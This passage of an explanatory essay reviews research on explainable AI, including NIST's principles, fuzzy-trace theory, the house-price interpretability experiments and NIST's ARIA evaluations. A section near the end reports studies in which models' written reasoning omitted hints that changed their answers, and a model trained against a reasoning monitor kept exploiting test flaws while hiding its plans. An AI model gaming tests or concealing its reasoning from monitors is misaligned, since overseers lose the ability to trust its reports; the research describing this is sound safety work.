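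NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the finished Risk Management Framework, cites both reports but follows Broniatowski's vocabulary. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which covers "how" the system made a decision. Interpretability is the meaning of the output in the context of the system's designed purpose, which covers "why" the system made the decision and what that means to the user. Transparency covers "what happened".

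"Why" is ambiguous here. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm rejects a rental applicant for having no rental history. That fact belongs to the interpretation because it tells the applicant what to do next. It may also be the largest factor in the equation, which would make it part of the explanation too. For a refused borrower, "why" probably means the factors the credit regulation requires lenders to describe, and a gist such as "you didn't make the cut" would not list them.

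In the framework, NIST also recommends that organizations tailor descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill. The passage doesn't mention personality, which may be sensible, since a hospital knows who its physicians are but probably hasn't measured their need for cognition. NIST is revising version 1.0, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which includes news from April 2026, so these definitions may change.

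### How strong is the argument?

Broniatowski relies heavily on one theory and has a stake in it, having published a mathematical model of it with Reyna in 2018. He claims that displays emphasizing gist inspire more trust, confidence and understanding, and the work he cites for this includes two papers Reyna co-authored, one on images explaining an arthritis treatment and one on an automated tutor. Much of the other evidence concerns medical decisions and choices between gambles. For his central claim that explanation and interpretation are distinct processes, he cites what he calls "preliminary data" about machine learning from *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020).

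Research by the engineer Jens Rasmussen also supports the idea that different tasks call for different levels of description. He studied how technical experts deal with complex systems such as nuclear power plants, and found that they move between levels of description. In a loan system, the top level is the purpose of recommending loans. Below it are the credit score, the neural network that calculates it, the computation and finally the physical machines. Asking "how?" leads down a level and asking "why?" leads up. Rasmussen's work does not show that people form all the levels in parallel, but designers could tailor explanations without accepting that part of the theory.

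Researchers including Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman dismissed NIST's four principles as myths. In their rival account, an explanation is essentially a causal mental model, a person's picture of what leads to what. Broniatowski agrees that causal stories help people understand a mechanism, but argues that people still have to interpret them before deciding. Jurors, for example, build a causal story from the evidence, but when they decide how much to award for an injury, they depend on cues that let them compare the sum with a meaningful reference point. This is a good argument that causal explanations aren't sufficient, but people still need them. A loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a credit card would help is asking a causal question.

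Klein is also known for naturalistic decision making, the view that experienced people recognize a situation as similar to earlier ones and act on the pattern. Broniatowski replies that recognition cannot fully explain how people decide, because prompting them to think of the same problem as medical or statistical can change which representation they use. The disagreement may matter little to a designer, since both accounts favor showing experts a result in terms they already know.

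He also writes that fuzzy-trace theory predicts decisions better than cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. He cites two papers for this, one of his own and one of Reyna's. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports "compelling support" for prospect theory, but its experiments were on language models. Models trained on human writing may reproduce human habits of choice without showing which theory explains those habits.

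Newer studies of people partly support the argument. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) asked 205 online workers to use a system for detecting web addresses that belonged to coordinated misinformation campaigns. Those who rated the system as interpretable were better at identifying these addresses. They also tended to have more mathematical ability and more confidence in that ability. This fits the claim that the same output is easier for some people to interpret than for others, but the correlation doesn't show that finding the system interpretable made people better at the task.

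Quan and Chin (2026), who are outside Broniatowski's circle, compared the two kinds of representation more directly in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*. In two experiments with 54 participants each, people chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time, taking notes and deciding when to stop. A chatbot summarized their notes either as a gist or in verbatim detail. People decided more accurately and confidently with the chatbot than without it, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would help. Gist summaries were associated with more efficient use of the evidence, while detailed ones encouraged people to explore more. So the better form may depend on the stage of the task as well as the person. However, the chatbot was summarizing people's own notes, not explaining an AI system's output.

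Professionals sometimes want an explanation to include the mechanism. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians inspected the importance of individual features and questions to see whether the AI's logic matched their own clinical reasoning, roughly as the mental-model account would predict. Familiar questionnaire scores also helped them make sense of a case, often as a story about the patient, which is closer to Broniatowski's idea of meaning in context. Participants in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred decision trees, which lay out the steps to a recommendation, to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. The study does not establish that the trees improved anyone's understanding or performance.

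Part of the 2021 argument has dated. Broniatowski described algorithms as "verbatim by their very nature" and left open how far a machine could produce interpretations without human experts. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (2025) describes how researchers have since used fuzzy-trace theory to build language-model systems that extract the gist of long texts. The chatbot in Quan and Chin's experiments wrote gists on request. A hospital could now have a language model turn a 7.6% risk into one sentence for a physician and another for a patient. The hospital would still have to decide whether 7.6% counts as "virtually nil" and check that neither sentence gives a reason the original system didn't use.

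## Do explanations fitted to their users help, and how can that be measured?

A hospital that gives physicians one explanation and patients another still has to find out whether either one helps. In the four-principles report, Phillips and colleagues review three ways to test whether an explanation is meaningful to people.

One measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, the person looks at a new case and predicts the result. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case with its result and predicts what would happen if some detail changed. For example, a refused loan applicant passes a small counterfactual test by correctly predicting whether paying off a credit card would have changed the decision.

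Researchers can also give people a task, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, as Lai and Tan did, and measure how quickly and accurately they do it with and without the explanation. Or researchers can ask people what they think of an explanation. Robert Hoffman, who called the four principles myths, co-wrote a satisfaction scale for this, which Phillips and colleagues cite.

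Ratings are easy to collect but can mislead, since an applicant can be satisfied with a false reason. Simulatability can mislead too, because someone may predict a model's answer exactly without noticing that it is wrong. Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which the measures gave conflicting results, but they do not say which measure should count most when that happens.

### The house-price experiments

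Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature of the apartment. One version used two features and added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

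Some participants saw these amounts (a "clear" model) and others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference in what people did therefore had to come almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported more confidence in it than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely and did no better on the estimation task, although their estimates would have been more accurate if they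 had followed them more closely.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the price. People who could see the model's workings, and so might have been expected to spot the problem, stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see them.

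| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did a clear model make its mistakes harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave an estimate before meeting the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

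The third experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box again produced no significant difference. But this time a clear model did not make mistakes harder to correct, perhaps because people had looked closely at each apartment before any model distracted them.

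The fourth experiment tested that idea. Some participants saw a message in red saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated prices, and it no longer mattered whether they could see how the model worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers had overloaded people. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments did not measure attention directly.

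The warning that helped alerted people when to be careful, without explaining how the model calculated a price. This is closer to NIST's principle of knowledge limits than to an explanation of the output. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were odd. A working system would have to detect such cases itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do it.

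Both NIST reports cite this study, but neither describes it quite accurately. Phillips and colleagues write that a less transparent model could be easier to simulate than a more transparent one. That was true of the eight-feature model, whose output people found harder to predict when they could see all its numbers. But the easiest version to predict was the transparent one with two features. They also call the linear models logistic.

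In NIST's psychological-foundations report, Broniatowski correctly says that transparency did not improve people's predictions and may have made mistakes harder to correct. But he defines transparency as having few features, whereas the experimenters varied the number of features and the visibility of the model's workings separately. A designer who relied on his summary might avoid models with few features. The experiments point toward using such models and hiding their workings until someone asks to see them, which is one of the researchers' own suggestions.

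The study has a more basic limit as evidence for NIST's view, because the researchers did not test whether an explanation works better when it suits the person who gets it. They assigned explanations at random to members of the public, so they tested only whether a simpler or more open model helps people in general.

### Newer studies of reliance and fit

Language models have made over-reliance a more pressing worry, because they attach a plausible explanation to almost everything. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied on the model's answers more when they came with supporting explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted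 itself. A visibly flawed explanation could therefore help people more than a convincing one, though they would probably rate it lower in a satisfaction survey.

The evidence for fitting explanations to individuals is less encouraging than Broniatowski's theory would suggest. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Robert Nimmo and colleagues (2024) studied 149 people using a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained why. Very few of the characteristics they examined mattered, and only age and the personality trait of openness were related to how well people actually understood the system. They questioned whether such fine personalization is worthwhile. Their result counts more against tailoring by personality than by role, because a developer and a loan applicant want to do different things with an explanation, whatever their personalities.

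In Quan and Chin's chatbot experiments, gist and detailed summaries each had advantages, which suggests that the form of an explanation can matter. But the experiments didn't compare a fitted explanation with a uniform one. None of these studies tested fitting directly. To do so, researchers could write one explanation for physicians and another for patients, then give half of each group the version meant for the other. If fitting helps, people should do better with the version written for their own group.

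Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) return to the measures Broniatowski left undeveloped in 2021. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, they describe a study meant to provide psychometric evaluations of the two properties, which they say people often conflate. Separate measures would make Broniatowski's theory easier to test. If people who understand a system's mechanism usually also understand what its output means for them, the distinction may matter less in practice than he argues.

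### People explain their own decisions poorly

Human explanations are a useful baseline for assessing a machine's. Phillips and colleagues judge human explanations by their own four principles, and people do badly on most of them. People can give reasons, but having to put a judgment into words sometimes makes the judgment worse. They are usually poor at detecting lies when asked outright whether a speaker is lying, but can do better on tasks that draw out the judgment indirectly. Experts also struggle to explain what they do, because much of it becomes automatic and hard to describe.

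People's explanations also don't reliably make sense to others. Forensic scientists have to explain evidence to juries, and Phillips and colleagues cite research showing that most types of explanation these scientists give are misleading or easily confused. People are somewhat better at knowing their limits. They misjudge how their ability compares with other people's, but their confidence in a particular decision gives some indication of whether it is right.

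Phillips and colleagues cite evidence on accuracy from experiments on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that the choice they are defending isn't the one they made. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked shoppers at a supermarket tasting stall to choose between two jams or two teas, then to sample their choice again and explain why they preferred it. In some trials the researchers had secretly switched the contents, so the shoppers were sampling the one they had rejected.

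Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This shows that someone can give a sincere and sensible explanation for a choice they never made, though not that people always invent the reasons for their real choices.

Phillips and colleagues leave open whether machines should match people or do much better. Matching people would mean accepting reasons that are often wrong, though one could argue that it is unfair to demand more of a bank's software than of its loan officers, who may not know why they refused someone. Machines are also easier to check, which is a practical reason to ask more of them. A bank can rerun its model on the same application with a different address and see whether the answer changes, but it cannot do that with a loan officer who remembers the first application.

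### Conversations with language models

The two-way explanations that were missing in 2021 now happen every day in conversations with language models. A patient can ask for a simpler account of a diagnosis, say which part was confusing, and ask what would change the recommendation. The model may also ask about the patient's symptoms. People can therefore adapt an explanation to themselves, without a designer having to guess their numeracy or personality.

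The conversation does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate. A language model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates other text, so the explanation can suit the reader and still be wrong about how the model reached the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like a record of the process.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning accurately explains its answer. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an orderly argument that left out the deciding factor.

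Those models are now old, and the figures may differ for newer ones. But training can make this kind of omission more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by exploiting flaws in the tests. They used a second model to check the first one's written reasoning, and penalized the first model when that reasoning showed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer mentioned the plans, so anyone who judged the training by that reasoning would have thought it was going well.

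Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning. The lesson also applies to human-centered explanation. If a company trains a chatbot to give explanations that users rate highly, the training rewards explanations that read well and may do little to make them true.

Counterfactual simulation can expose some misleading explanations. If an explanation attributes a loan denial to the applicant's debts when the system really relied on the address, people who believe it will wrongly predict that a new address would make no difference. Researchers can test that prediction by changing the address and running the system again.

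### What ARIA tests

Greene's recent work on evaluating AI has largely been part of NIST's ARIA program. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, including Greene, (2024) argue that after learning what a system outputs, an evaluator still needs to know whether people will see the output, how they will make sense of it, and what they will do next.

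ARIA has three levels of testing. In model testing, a script sends the application fixed prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task. Trained annotators then assess the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers fill in questionnaires.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on the pilot, which covered seven applications from five organizations. It used three scenarios with low stakes:

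- TV Spoilers, in which a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, stood in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner, in which it had to respect dietary needs, stood in for the risks of personalization.
- Pathfinder, in which it gave travel advice, stood in for the risk of confident falsehoods.

Some of the scripted prompts test whether advice fits the person. In one, the user tells the Pathfinder application that a friend uses a wheelchair and asks how that changes its preferred option. This is close to Greene's "know thy user", but it applies to advice, not explanations.

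The annotators reviewed 508 conversations. In NIST's (2025) calibrated results, they judged that an application had broken its rules in 49 cases and had followed them in 218. An application could break a rule by withholding permitted information or by releasing prohibited information.

ARIA combines all this evidence in a measurement tree, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes. Greene also co-wrote that paper. The individual results sit at the bottom of the tree, and each point above them summarizes those below it. Suppose the results are 1, 3, 2 and 2, grouped in pairs. Averaging at every point gives the pairs scores of 2 and 2 and a top score of 2, while taking the maximum gives them 3 and 2 and a top score of 3. A reader can stop at the top score or follow it down to the data, so the tree is itself a kind of explanation with an adjustable level of detail.

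NIST's example scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| *Field testing, annotators only* | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| *Field testing, users only* | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
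| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each is a different application doing a different task. Within a column, the overall score matches the worst of the three levels. Averaging the levels would have given the meal planner about 4.2 instead of 6.3, so the overall score depends heavily on how the levels are combined. In the field tests, meal planner users' answers implied less risk than the annotators found, while TV application users' answers implied more. Greenberg and colleagues say that until they have better ways of handling uncertainty, the trees are better for describing systems than for ranking them.

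The pilot did not test explanations directly. Field testers rated whether the information was helpful, accurate and easy to understand, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. No question asked whether the application had given reasons or whether those reasons were true. The item about being easy to understand comes closest to the Meaningful principle, but it is missing from the example scores.

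That omission makes sense because those scores cover only validity and reliability. But ARIA's designers built the scoring around ten dimensions, according to *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick & West. These include all seven of the Risk Management Framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is being explainable and interpretable. ARIA would also suit the missing experiment on fitted explanations, since it already brings people and applications together and asks what the people would do next.

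The program is still active. On 18 September 2026, NIST released a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Its seven authors include Greene and Mark Przybocki, both of whom also co-wrote the four-principles report. In August, NIST had published a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

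NIST's work on explanation specifically is much less visible. NIST no longer updates its explainability research page, *AI Research* (2020), according to a notice on the page. The page still describes a plan to write "a metrologist's guide to AI systems" that would clarify the field's confusing terminology. The notice alone doesn't show that NIST has given up on the subject, and explainability remains part of the Risk Management Framework.
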